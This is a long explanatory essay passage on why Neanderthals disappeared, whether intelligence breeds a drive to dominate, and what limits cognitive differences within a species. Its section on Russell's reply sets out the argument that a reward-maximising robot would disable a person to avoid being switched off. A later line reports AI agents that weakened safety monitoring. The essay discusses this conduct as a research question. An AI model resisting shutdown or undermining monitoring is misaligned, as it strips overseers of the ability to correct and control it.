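Neanderthals may have been less healthy than modern humans throughout their history. Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen estimated in 2016 that harmful mutations had made them at least 40% less fit. Neanderthals had carried this burden for hundreds of thousands of years, so it cannot by itself explain why they disappeared when they did. But it could have put them at a disadvantage once they had competitors.

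### Migration and chance

Kolodny and Feldman showed that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without any advantage. In their model, Europe has room for a fixed number of bands. At each step, one band dies out and a copy of another takes its territory, both chosen at random regardless of group. Bands of modern humans occasionally arrive from Africa, but no Neanderthals migrate there.

Under these rules, the Neanderthals are certain to disappear eventually, even though neither group is better at competing. More modern humans will arrive if those in Europe die out, whereas the Neanderthals there have no such replacements.

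Chance could explain the Neanderthals' disappearance only if territories changed hands often enough. Kolodny and Feldman assumed an overlap of 12,000 years and considered a population of 5,000 in bands of 50. Chance was then a plausible explanation if each territory changed hands at least once every 500 years or so, or about 24 times in all. If the overlap lasted only 7,000 years, each territory would have had to change hands about every 290 years. In this model, the number of changes needed rises in proportion to the number of bands. With 50,000 people in bands of the same size, each territory would have had to change hands about once a generation, which seems too often.

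One-way migration matters a great deal in this model but is not essential. Kolodny and Feldman also ran simulations in which Africa had ten times as many bands as Europe and equal numbers migrated in each direction. Neanderthals replaced modern humans in only about 10% of them.

Kolodny and Feldman argue that the replacement alone is not evidence of an advantage, because it could have happened without one, but they do not claim that the two groups were equal. They also point out that chance can overwhelm a small advantage in a small population. Among a few hundred or a few thousand people, an advantage of 0.1% to 1% might make little difference.

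The best evidence against equality between Neanderthals and modern humans is that population densities in many parts of Europe rose two- to tenfold during the replacement and the 10,000 years after it. If more modern humans could live on the same land, they had an advantage by then. Kolodny and Feldman reply that the new tools and art of this period may have resulted from the expansion instead of causing it. Modern humans reached Siberia, East Asia and Australia without the full set of these innovations, which appeared there only 10,000 to 20,000 years later.

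### Absorption

Neanderthals could also have disappeared by merging with modern humans, as the grey duck is merging with the mallard in New Zealand. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculated how long this would take. They assumed that small groups of modern humans repeatedly joined Neanderthal communities, that everyone interbred freely, and that neither group's genes gave an advantage. They also assumed an unlimited supply of modern humans.

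If immigrants make up a fraction χ (the Greek letter chi) of the community in each round, the share of Neanderthal genes left after j rounds is:

q = (1 − χ)^j

For example, with 5% immigrants in each round, 95% of the original Neanderthal share remains after one round and about 60% after ten. After 103 rounds, 0.5% remains, and about 99% of people have inherited the modern human version of any given gene from both parents. At one round per century, this takes a little over 10,000 years, or about 26,000 years with 2% immigrants. Amadei and colleagues conclude that absorption could have replaced nearly all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years. Even the lower figure is longer than most estimates of the overlap in Europe.

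The model also implies that many late Neanderthals should have had modern human ancestors. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for this ancestry and found none. DNA from a recent ancestor comes in long blocks, which break up over the generations. The team expected to find several blocks longer than one centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance, if interbreeding had occurred within the previous 500 generations. The longest block that might have been modern human DNA measured 0.41 centimorgans. Geneticists now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived within the past 50,000 years, and none shows recent modern human ancestry.

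Amadei and colleagues had anticipated this objection, because earlier genomes also supported it. They suggest that the late individuals we can still recognise as Neanderthals came from unusually isolated communities. This is possible, especially in Belgium, where the two groups may not have overlapped, but it becomes less convincing with each unmixed Neanderthal that geneticists find.

Another possibility is that children with one Neanderthal parent usually grew up among modern humans. This would explain why early modern humans had recent Neanderthal ancestors but late Neanderthals had no recent modern human ancestors. Neanderthal groups would then have shrunk as some members left, but the groups' genes would not have been diluted in the way Amadei's team describes.

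The small amount of Neanderthal DNA in living people also suggests that absorption was not the main cause. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, simulated a population spreading across Europe and replacing the people already there. Even when people strongly preferred partners from their own group, the newcomer population often ended up with mostly local genes. This happened because the few newcomers at the front of the expansion had children with locals, and their descendants then settled the next area and had children with the locals there. If modern humans had spread like this, their descendants should have far more than 2% Neanderthal DNA. Interbreeding was probably rarer than in these simulations, or the children of mixed couples were less likely to survive and reproduce.

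### Climate

Neanderthals lived through repeated ice ages, so anyone who attributes their disappearance to climate has to explain why the last cold phases were different. Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* describes a 2020 study by the climate scientist Axel Timmermann, who simulated Neanderthals and modern humans spreading through a changing climate. He could reproduce the Neanderthals' rapid disappearance only by assuming that modern humans were better at using scarce food. Without that assumption, the other causes he tested, including abrupt climate change and interbreeding, were not enough.

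Climate could still have weakened the Neanderthals. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) simulated Neanderthals and modern humans in Spain and Portugal between about 50,000 and 38,000 years ago. It used the local climate and the locations of archaeological sites to estimate where each group could live. In the simulations, Neanderthals were mostly confined to coastal areas and already declining when modern humans arrived, and an earlier cold phase probably sped up their extinction.

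Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* that Neanderthals retreated to southwestern France during an earlier cold period and then recolonised much of Europe, largely replacing older Neanderthal lineages. They combined ten new sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, with 49 older ones. Of the 22 late Neanderthals in the combined set, 20 belonged to a single lineage that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago. Archaeological sites became concentrated in southern France during the cold period before that and later spread out again.

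The same study found that the effective population size of Neanderthals fell sharply between about 44,500 and 42,000 years ago. Effective population size is the number of breeding individuals that would account for the observed genetic diversity, and it is usually much smaller than the actual population. Neanderthals had recovered from the earlier contraction when there were no modern humans in Europe. The second decline began a few thousand years after modern humans arrived, and Neanderthals never recovered. This difference suggests that climate alone was not responsible, though a comparison of two declines cannot prove it.

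This sharp decline is consistent with the finding by Bossoms Mesa and colleagues that late Neanderthals had not lost genetic diversity. The woman from Goyet probably lived just before the decline, and a brief fall in numbers has little effect on diversity. A population of effective size N loses a fraction 1/(2N) of its diversity each generation, so one with an effective size of 1,000 would lose only about 5% in 2,500 years. However, mitochondrial DNA traces only the maternal line, so it is a less reliable record of population size than whole genomes.

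Researchers also disagree about how much land was suitable for Neanderthals. Fotiadou and colleagues estimate that the area shrank to a low point about 65,000 years ago. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, a 2025 study, instead finds that the suitable area stayed the same or grew while the population fell. It suggests that Neanderthals may have become trapped in southern regions that were growing less suitable, unable to reach better land in central Europe.

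### Why earlier expansions failed

Any explanation based on an inborn advantage has to account for the modern humans who reached the Levant about 120,000 years ago and then died out. Their brains were already as large as those of the people who later replaced the Neanderthals. If modern humans were always more intelligent than Neanderthals, that was not enough for those early groups to survive.

The rounder brain shape that modern humans developed later might have improved their thinking. Another possible explanation is accumulated knowledge, which could have grown without any change in the brain. Modern humans may also have become more numerous in Africa, so that more of them migrated. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, failed expansions are expected because most bands that arrive die out before one spreads.

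Disease could explain both why modern humans took so long to spread into Neanderthal territory and why they eventually replaced the Neanderthals. In 2019, Gili Greenbaum and colleagues modelled two groups that carried different diseases and were vulnerable to each other's, so at first neither could move far into the other's territory. Interbreeding gradually spread genes for resistance, and the group that began with more diseases, presumably the modern humans from the tropics, was able to expand first. The model shows that this could have happened, but nobody has identified a disease that killed Neanderthals.

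Reich proposes that an even earlier expansion partly succeeded, when people related to modern humans spread into Europe between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago with a new method of making stone tools. In his hypothesis, they took in so many local genes that their descendants, the Neanderthals, inherited only about 5% of their DNA from the newcomers. This would explain why the Neanderthals' mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes are closer to ours than the rest of their genome is. Reich's simulations show that most of this pattern is feasible, but he needs an extra assumption, such as natural selection, to explain why both the mitochondrial DNA and the Y chromosome survived.

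Modern humans had setbacks as they replaced the Neanderthals. Some of the first modern humans in Europe, including a group that lived at Ranis in Germany about 45,000 years ago, left no known descendants among living people. Small groups of Neanderthals or modern humans could easily die out, but more modern humans kept arriving.

The most plausible explanation is a combination of causes. Neanderthals were few and scattered, and climate sometimes reduced their numbers further. Modern humans took over land from which Neanderthals might otherwise have recovered, and absorbed some of them. The same land later held a larger population of modern humans, so they probably had some advantage, but it may have come from knowledge, social ties or health rather than greater intelligence.

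### What specialists think

For *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021) asked 216 people, most of them academic researchers, to rate from 0 to 6 how much various factors had contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance.

| Factor | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Small population size | 4.44 |
| Climate | 3.20 |
| Social advantages of modern humans | 3.19 |
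| Inbreeding | 3.12 |
| Random fluctuations in births, deaths and sex ratio | 3.03 |
| Epidemics | 2.76 |
| Allee effects | 2.74 |
| Economic advantages of modern humans | 2.63 |
| Technological advantages of modern humans | 2.60 |
| Cognitive advantages of modern humans | 2.19 |
| Physical advantages of modern humans | 1.51 |

Small population size was clearly the most favoured explanation and produced the least disagreement. But Neanderthal populations had been small for hundreds of thousands of years, so this better explains why they were vulnerable than why they disappeared when they did. The relatively high rating for inbreeding predates the genetic evidence from 2026.

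The survey did not list absorption as an option, and only two respondents added it themselves. About 29% of the researchers the team contacted directly took part, and others joined through Twitter, so the sample may not be representative. Krist Vaesen, who led the survey, had also led the 2019 study that attributed the extinction to small populations.

Cognitive advantages ranked second to last, but opinions about them varied widely. Vaesen's team also tested whether researchers' political and social attitudes could explain such disagreements, for instance whether those who favoured social hierarchies were more likely to believe modern humans were superior. They found no meaningful connection.

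## Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

Modern humans could have replaced the Neanderthals without wanting to, but many fears about AI concern machines that want power. LeCun has argued for years that intelligence doesn't create this desire. In 2023, according to The Decoder, he wrote that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence" and that the smartest humans are not the dominant ones. In February 2026, he told a conference in India that humans have the desire because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines will have it only if people hardwire it into them, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*. His favourite example is the orangutan, which he describes as intelligent but without any drive to dominate, because it isn't social.

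Biologists have good evidence that dominance doesn't depend on intelligence. But LeCun is wrong about orangutans, and intelligence does help people become leaders, though only modestly.

### Why animals fight and why they give way

In 1973, the biologist John Maynard Smith and the self-taught theorist George Price asked why animals of the same species usually threaten or push each other instead of fighting to the death. They argued that restraint can benefit the individual, whereas many biologists then believed that animals held back for the good of their species. Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that Maynard Smith and Price's paper used a more complicated model than the hawk–dove game, which people often credit to it.

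In the hawk–dove game, two animals compete for a resource that adds V to the winner's fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its fitness by C. A dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* uses a V of 2 and a C of 10. Two equally strong hawks each have an even chance of winning 2 or losing 10, so each averages −4. Two doves share the resource and get 1 each.

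| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a hawk | −4 | 2 |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | 1 |

In a population of doves, a single hawk gets 2 from each encounter while the doves get 1, so hawks spread. In a population of hawks, a single dove gets 0 while the hawks average −4, so doves spread. If hawks make up a share p of the population, the average payoffs are:

hawk: −4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 6p

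dove: 0p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − p

These are equal when p is 0.2, so the population settles at 20% hawks. In general, the stable share is V/C if an injury costs more than the resource is worth, and otherwise every animal should be a hawk. At 20% hawks, the average payoff is 0.8, which is less than the 1 that each animal would get if all were doves. Natural selection can therefore maintain aggression that leaves the whole population worse off. This doesn't require intelligence, since each animal could simply inherit its strategy.

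Real animals also differ in fighting ability, which depends on traits such as size, strength and weapons. Doi and Nakamaru (2023), in *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy*, calculate the chance that animal A beats animal B as:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x_A − x_B)/a))

Here x_A and x_B are the two animals' fighting abilities, and luck matters more when a is larger. A wins about 73% of fights if its advantage equals a, and about 95% if its advantage is three times a.

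If V is 2 and C is 10, fighting a determined opponent is better than retreating only when the chance of winning is above 10/12, or about 83%. An animal should therefore avoid fighting an equal, and both sides benefit from finding out who is stronger before anyone gets hurt. Red deer stags, for example, roar at each other, then walk side by side, and usually lock antlers only if neither has backed down. Once two animals have learned which of them tends to win, the weaker can avoid injury by giving way, and the stronger gets the resource without a fight. A dominance hierarchy results from many such relationships within a group.

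Some animals fight to the death. Leimar and McNamara explain that this happens when the loser would have little chance of reproducing later. Newly emerged honeybee queens kill one another, even though they are probably sisters, because at most one can inherit the colony.

### Hierarchies in small-brained animals

The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe began recording which hens pecked which when he was ten. He published his observations in 1922 and gave biology the idea of a pecking order. In *The centennial of the pecking order*, Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022) concluded that nearly all animal societies have some kind of dominance hierarchy. A companion paper, *DomArchive*, collects records of more than 243,000 contests and displays of submission from 135 species.

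Many of these animals have very small brains. Paper wasp queens often start a nest together and fight over rank, and the winner lays most of the eggs. *Dynamic neurogenomic responses to social interactions and dominance outcomes* (Uy, Jernigan and colleagues, 2021) describes a species in which the wasps recognise each other by facial markings. Bumblebee workers that have lost their queen form stable ranks that don't depend on body size, according to *The Neuropeptide Neuroparsin-A Regulates the Establishment of Dominance Hierarchy in Bumblebees*. *Integrating behaviour, physiology, and immune response to social stress in fish* notes that one rainbow trout or a small group may dominate the others and take more of the food.

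Living in a hierarchy may favour certain kinds of reasoning. If A beats B and B beats C, an animal that can infer that A would beat C may avoid a damaging fight. Researchers tested paper wasps on this kind of inference by training them with pairs of colours, in which one colour was safe and the other came with an electric shock. The wasps later chose correctly between colours they had never seen together. In a similar test with smells, honeybees didn't seem to form a ranking, according to *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*. This may be because honeybee workers don't compete for individual rank as wasps do. If so, competition for rank can encourage some forms of intelligence, but wasps show that animals can compete for rank without much intelligence.

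### Rivalry among male orangutans

To show that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, LeCun also needs an intelligent animal that lacks one. Orangutans may not qualify, even though adults spend most of their time alone, because males compete intensely for fertile females. Very few females are fertile at any time, since each gives birth only about once every 7.6 years.

Knott, Scott and colleagues (2019), in *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk*, describe injuries from this competition at Gunung Palung in Borneo. Of the males that researchers had followed for at least five days, 81% had wounds inflicted by other orangutans. Some had lost an eye, and others had damaged fingers and toes. The only injured female on record there was a young mother who lost part of a foot at about the time her infant disappeared. Knott and colleagues suspect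 that a male attacked her and killed the infant, though nobody saw it.

Wounds are evidence of fighting but not of dominance, which requires one animal to consistently give way to another. In *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males* (2023), van Noordwijk, LaBarge and colleagues looked for such relationships at Tuanan, another site in Borneo. Adult males with large cheek pads, called flanges, consistently displaced those without them. Relationships among flanged males changed too quickly to form a stable hierarchy, partly because rivals rarely met. In 15 years, the team saw only 132 hostile encounters in which it could identify both males.

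Hierarchies seem to be more stable on Sumatra. There, the dominant flanged male in an area can have a near-monopoly on mating with fertile females, according to *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans*. *Active self-treatment of a facial wound with a biologically active plant* describes Rakus, a Sumatran male who had recently grown his flanges and was fighting other males, apparently to become dominant. He also treated a wound on his face with a medicinal plant, so intelligence and a drive for dominance can occur in the same orangutan.

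Female orangutans compete much less than males. Knott's team recorded 97 cases of aggression between females in 7,041 periods of observation, and none involved physical contact. At Tuanan, however, a young female attacked an older one, who died after a male joined in. Zador and LeCun acknowledged in their Scientific American article that male orangutans sometimes fight over females, but LeCun left out the males when he later said that orangutans lack domination behaviour.

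A solitary life therefore doesn't prevent competition for dominance. But the difference between the sexes supports LeCun's main point better than his own version of the example does. Nobody has shown that male orangutans are more intelligent than females, yet males fight far more. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking is tied more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. Hormones may help produce the behaviour, but it evolved because a male who displaces his rivals can father more offspring, while a female gains much less from fighting.

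### Rank and cognitive ability in animals

High-ranking animals do not consistently do better on cognitive tests, as they would if intelligence and dominance usually went together. Dominant starlings, meadow voles and mountain chickadees have done better on learning or memory tasks, but subordinate long-tailed macaques have beaten dominant ones at complex problems, according to *Group social rank is associated with performance on a spatial learning task*.

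The evidence from mice is also inconsistent. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Social Dominance Status* (Varholick, Bailoo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 20 studies of male laboratory mice and found little systematic difference between dominant and subordinate animals. Five of the eight comparisons of cognition showed no difference, and eight were too few to combine statistically. *Potential cross-species correlations in social hierarchy and memory*, a study of young mice, found that the two highest-ranking mice in each cage of four recognised a familiar object an hour later, while the two lowest-ranking mice did not.

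Some differences may result from rank instead of causing it. Langley, van Horik and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between social rank and spatial learning in pheasants, Phasianus colchicus*, tested how well chicks learned which of two wells contained a mealworm, released them, and recaptured some of the males as adults. How well a chick learned did not predict its adult rank, but an adult's most recent rank predicted how well it learned. The first finding is weak evidence that early learning ability doesn't affect rank, because the team recaptured only 11 males that it had reared. Low-ranking animals may also hide what they know. Rhesus macaques that had already solved a food task stopped using the solution when dominant animals were present.

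Guadagno and Triki (2024), in *Executive functions and brain morphology*, compared dominant and subordinate cichlid fish on three abilities: adapting when the rewarded colour changed, going round a transparent barrier, and remembering where an object had gone. The two groups did not differ on any of them. Rank in this species depends on size, which is also one of the best predictors of rank in rodents. Spotted hyenas and many monkeys inherit their rank from their mothers, so even a very clever individual may have little chance of rising.

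### Intelligence and leadership in humans

Human leadership differs from dominance among hens because people often follow a leader voluntarily. Researchers who study status distinguish dominance, which relies on force or threat, from prestige, which people grant to those with useful knowledge or skills. Intelligence could help someone gain prestige even if it didn't help them frighten others.

In 2004, Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of intelligence in many of the samples. At the higher figure, intelligence accounts for about 7% of the variation in leadership, and someone two standard deviations above average in leadership has an expected IQ of only about 108.

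A 1986 meta-analysis by Robert Lord and colleagues found a corrected correlation of about 0.50, but it measured whether people were seen as leaders. Judge's team found that leadership was more closely related to how intelligent a person seemed than to their score on a written test. Part of the higher figure may therefore reflect people's assumption that leaders must be clever.

Lord's team also found a correlation of 0.13 between a dominant personality and being seen as a leader. In 2002, Judge and other colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between dominance and leadership. These estimates are too far apart to tell whether intelligence or dominance matters more for leadership.

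Very high intelligence may be a disadvantage for some leaders. In 2017, John Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 managers and found that coworkers' ratings of the managers' leadership rose with IQ up to about 120, then fell. One possible reason is that people find it harder to understand or identify with a leader much more intelligent than they are.

Studies of people in real positions of power have had similar results. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer used the scores of more than a million Swedish men on tests taken for compulsory military service. The typical chief executive of a large company had scored higher at age 18 than about 83% of the population, which means that about one man in six had scored higher than he did.

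LeCun is therefore right that the smartest people do not usually rule, but intelligence may still affect who does. These studies also measure who becomes a leader, not who wants to. A highly intelligent person might be good at leading but have little interest in it, or want power and never get it. The correlation between intelligence and leadership could come from ability alone, so it is not evidence that intelligence creates a desire for power.

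### Breeding foxes for tameness

If aggression were an unavoidable part of intelligence, breeders could not reduce aggression without harming intelligence. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began a relevant experiment in 1959, breeding silver foxes from fur farms and choosing parents only by how they reacted to people. His team tested whether each cub bit, fled from or approached a person who tried to touch it, and usually allowed only about 5% of males and 20% of females to breed.

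The geneticist Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with Belyaev and continued it after his death, reported the results in 1999. By the tenth generation, 18% of the cubs belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. The share rose to 35% by the twentieth generation and to 70–80% by the late 1990s. The team bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became more hostile.

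Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the foxes' ancestors came from Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already selected some animals for tameness. The experiment therefore didn't begin with wild foxes, which may help explain why it worked so quickly. But ordinary farm foxes with similar ancestry remained much warier of people, so the experiment's selection did have an effect.

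There is less evidence about the foxes' intelligence. In 2005, Brian Hare and colleagues found that tame cubs followed a human's pointing gesture as well as dog puppies did, and better than ordinary farm foxes. The tame cubs might have done better only because they were less afraid of people and paid them more attention. In 2021, Erin Hecht and colleagues found that both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter than ordinary farm foxes. This was unexpected, because domestic animals usually have smaller brains than their wild relatives. Nobody has given the foxes a broad set of cognitive tests, but there is no sign so far that becoming tame made them less intelligent.

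Belyaev selected against fear and aggression towards people, not against competition between foxes, so a fox that licks its keeper may still fight another fox for food. But the experiment does show that selection can greatly change how an animal treats others without any obvious loss of ability.

### Russell's reply

When LeCun shared the Scientific American article on Facebook in September 2019, Russell replied that it had missed the point, because a machine would protect itself as a step towards almost any goal. The researcher Steve Omohundro had made this argument in 2008. Bostrom later called it instrumental convergence, because many goals share the same useful steps, including gaining resources.

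Russell's example was again a robot that fetches coffee. He described it as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, each action leads to various outcomes with known probabilities, and some outcomes bring a reward. Suppose delivering the coffee brings a reward of 1, and there is a 5% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way. The robot's expected reward is then 0.95. If it can press a button that disables the person without reducing its reward, its expected reward rises to 1, so pressing the button is the best choice. This holds however small the chance of being switched off, and it doesn't require the robot to have any fear, hatred or ambition.

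Zador objected that attacking people is risky, since they might retaliate or build other robots for protection. In the example, if pressing the button reduced the robot's expected reward by 0.1, to 0.9, the robot should leave the person alone. He added that an all-powerful robot could protect itself without hurting anyone, for instance by putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

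Zador's objection shows that the conclusion depends on how difficult and risky it is for a machine to avoid being switched off. The objection is less reassuring about very capable machines, because they would probably find easier and safer ways to avoid it and so might resist when a weaker robot would not.

LeCun's main reply was that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He compared it to building a car without brakes. He said designers could limit a machine's goals, correct them when problems appeared, and build other machines to stop one that went wrong. He also noted that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

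Russell pointed to Facebook, which had maximised clicks and then had to change course because this was the wrong objective. LeCun saw the same case as people noticing a mistake and fixing it. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, concluded that they mostly disagreed about whether people can reliably make machines' goals match human values and about how much risk of failure is acceptable.

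Alexander Turner and colleagues gave Russell's side of the argument a firmer mathematical basis in 2021. They proved that in many Markov decision processes, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep more options open. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on allows a choice of nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the best for a given goal, staying on is better for nine goals out of ten. But the theorem is about optimal strategies, and a trained system may not follow one. Designers also don't choose goals at random, and could pick one that makes shutdown acceptable.

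### Why animals cannot settle the argument

LeCun is right to reject the claim that intelligence always brings a drive to dominate. One intelligent animal without such a drive would refute it, and female orangutans come close. Evidence from wasps, fish and hens suggests that such drives come from competition and natural selection, not from intelligence.

Russell's argument doesn't depend on intelligence bringing a drive to dominate. He predicts that a capable system will seek control when control helps it achieve its goal and takes little effort or risk. A female orangutan wants food and safety for herself and her infant, and dominating other orangutans would gain her little, so her behaviour is consistent with his argument. In the 2019 exchange, LeCun used orangutans to argue that goals a system adopts as a means to an end are much weaker than those built into it. But an orangutan that avoids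 a fight may be following an instinct rather than working out what it could do with power.

Biologists also can't learn from animals whether a being with no survival instinct would decide to protect itself in order to achieve something else, because all animals have evolved survival instincts. Testing the argument requires systems that pursue goals but did not evolve, and the most relevant ones are AI systems.

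Humans' treatment of other species is a closer parallel to Russell's argument than rivalry among orangutans is. People have harmed most species while getting food, timber and land, without wanting to dominate them.

AI systems now also provide some direct evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions, though the company could not satisfactorily explain why.

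## What limits differences in cognitive ability within a species

Yudkowsky argues that the village idiot and Einstein are close together in intelligence, partly because sexual reproduction forces the members of a species to share one basic design. The genetics behind this argument is largely sound, but it limits the kinds of difference between people much more than the size of those differences.

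### Why members of a species share one design

Every person is genetically unique, yet nearly everyone has two lungs, a pancreas and the ability to learn a language. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, explain how both can be true. Their argument concerns complex adaptations such as the eye, which have many interdependent parts that natural selection has shaped for some function. Building one takes hundreds or thousands of genes. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, a shuffling that geneticists call recombination. If some people had genes for one kind of eye and others for a very different kind, their children would inherit parts of both and probably be unable to see. A complex adaptation can survive this shuffling only if practically everyone has the whole set of genes for it.

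Small variations are easier to tolerate than large ones. An engine will run with a slightly worse version of one part, but a part with a radically different design will stop it unless the other parts change to match.

The many coordinated differences between men and women are not an exception, because both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both kinds of body, and a single gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them. Tooby and Cosmides named the wrong gene for the switch, since biologists identified the right one, SRY, only later in 1990, but the error doesn't affect the principle.

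Yudkowsky applied the argument to intelligence in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). He imagined an adaptation that needs six genes, each with a frequency of 10%. The chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so the genes would almost never help and natural selection could not spread them. Complex adaptations therefore must evolve one gene at a time, with each new gene building on others that nearly everyone already has. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein had "very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot". At most, Einstein had a lucky combination of minor improvements, and each of his children inherited about half of them.

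The one-in-a-million figure is too low for humans if one copy of each gene is enough. People have two copies of most genes, so 19% would have at least one copy of a gene with a frequency of 10%, and about one person in 21,000 would have all six genes. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a gene can spread even if only 20% of the population has the other gene it depends on, as long as it does no harm in everyone else. A complex adaptation can therefore start more easily than the original figure implies, but its genes should still eventually become nearly universal.

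Some animals have several designs within one sex. Most male ruffs, which are wading birds, defend small courtship territories, but some wait beside the territory holders and a few look like females. In 2016, two teams traced these types to a stretch of about 100 genes that was reversed on its chromosome roughly four million years ago. The reversed stretch rarely recombines with the normal version, so birds inherit its genes as a block. Tooby and Cosmides argued that nothing on this scale had happened in humans, and nobody has since found a block of genes that divides people into cognitive types.

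### What a shared design allows

Tooby and Cosmides acknowledge that two people can share a design that works much better in one of them. Everyone's stomach has the same parts, for example, but stomachs differ in size, shape and acidity. Tooby and Cosmides compare the effect of genetic differences on the mind to 10,000 microscopic injuries, and a few larger ones, scattered at random through otherwise identical brains. They expect people to differ in memory, verbal skill and many other abilities as a result.

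A single faulty gene can greatly reduce cognitive ability. People with phenylketonuria cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. Without treatment, phenylalanine builds up and usually causes severe intellectual disability, even though their brains have the same parts as anyone else's. A special diet started soon after birth prevents most of the damage. Yudkowsky excludes cases like this, in which a mutation disables part of the design. But many smaller faults could also add up to a large difference between two people without a recognised disorder.

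The argument from recombination therefore supports Yudkowsky's spacing as a scale of design, but it says little about performance.

### Why selection has not removed the differences

Natural selection tends to reduce genetic variation, because the better version of a gene spreads until everyone has it. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation that is associated with genetic differences in a given population and environment. It can be close to zero even for a trait that depends entirely on genes. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, for instance, so most differences in leg number among adults come from accidents and surgery.

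Tooby and Cosmides infer that a highly heritable trait has probably not mattered much in evolution. Intelligence is a puzzle on this view because it seems useful but is clearly heritable. *The Nature of Intelligence* (Bock, Goode and Webb, 2000) collects the papers and discussions from a symposium on this puzzle.

One solution is that mutation keeps replacing the variation that selection removes. Suppose a harmful version of a gene has frequency q and reduces its bearers' number of offspring by a fraction s for each copy. Selection removes about s × q of the gene pool's copies in each generation, while new mutations add about μ (the Greek letter mu). The frequency stops changing when the two are equal:

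q = μ/s

Harmful mutations remain in a population at a frequency where new ones arise as fast as selection removes them, which is called mutation–selection balance. If one gene copy in 100,000 acquires a harmful mutation each generation, and the mutation reduces its carrier's number of offspring by 1%, the harmful version's frequency settles at 0.00001/0.01, or 0.1%. The brain depends on thousands of genes. If 10,000 genes each had harmful versions at this frequency, the average person would carry 20 harmful copies, but by chance some people would carry about 11 and others about 29.

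Very weak selection leaves more variation, because chance can make a slightly harmful gene variant common. Chance outweighs selection roughly when the selection coefficient, s, is less than 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. *Is missing heritability actually missing?*, a 2026 blog post, uses an N of 15,000 for the human lineage, which gives a threshold of about 0.003%.

Studies of cognitive test scores fit this account fairly well. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 455,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research database. It used test scores where they were available and estimated the rest from related information, such as education. It found 550 separate common variants (places where people's DNA often differs) that were associated with scores. Common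 variants typically each change a score by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Rare variants that damage an important gene can lower it by 0.25 to 1 standard deviations.

Rare variants explain less of the variation than their large effects might suggest, because so few people have them. If each copy of a variant changes the score by β standard deviations, it accounts for this share of the variation:

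share = 2q(1 − q)β²

A variant with a frequency of 50% and an effect of 0.02 accounts for 0.02% of the variation, 40 times as much as a variant with a frequency of 0.001% and an effect of 0.5, which accounts for 0.0005%. Zhu and colleagues, in *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints* (2026), conclude that selection acts strongly on the genes behind brain-related traits, which would help keep variants with large effects rare.

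Trade-offs can also preserve variation. If one version of a gene helps with one thing and harms another, natural selection may never eliminate either that version or its alternative. At the symposium, the geneticist David Houle described how to tell trade-offs from harmful mutations. Trade-offs should make some traits worse as others improve, whereas a harmful mutation should make many traits worse at once. When he let mutations build up in fruit flies for 44 generations while preventing natural selection, traits such as fertility and lifespan tended to decline together. He estimated that mutation accounts for at least about 20% of the genetic variation in such traits in fruit flies, and possibly much more.

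People who do well on one cognitive test also tend to do well on others. This would happen if harmful mutations affected many abilities, but good schooling or poor health could produce the same pattern. Houle also doubted that anyone could work out how intelligence affected reproduction in the past, because modern people live in conditions as unnatural as those of water fleas in a glass jar. Genetic variants associated with higher test scores are slightly more common in people with autism, which is some evidence for trade-offs in humans, but nobody knows whether such trade-offs have helped to maintain the variation in cognitive ability.

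Tooby and Cosmides preferred another explanation, that differences in the mind might be a side effect of defence against parasites. Parasites adapt to the proteins most common in their hosts, so individuals with rare proteins have an advantage. This explains the variety of immune genes well, but it is less convincing for intelligence, because the variants that van den Berg and colleagues found are mostly linked to genes active in the brain.

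### The environment's share

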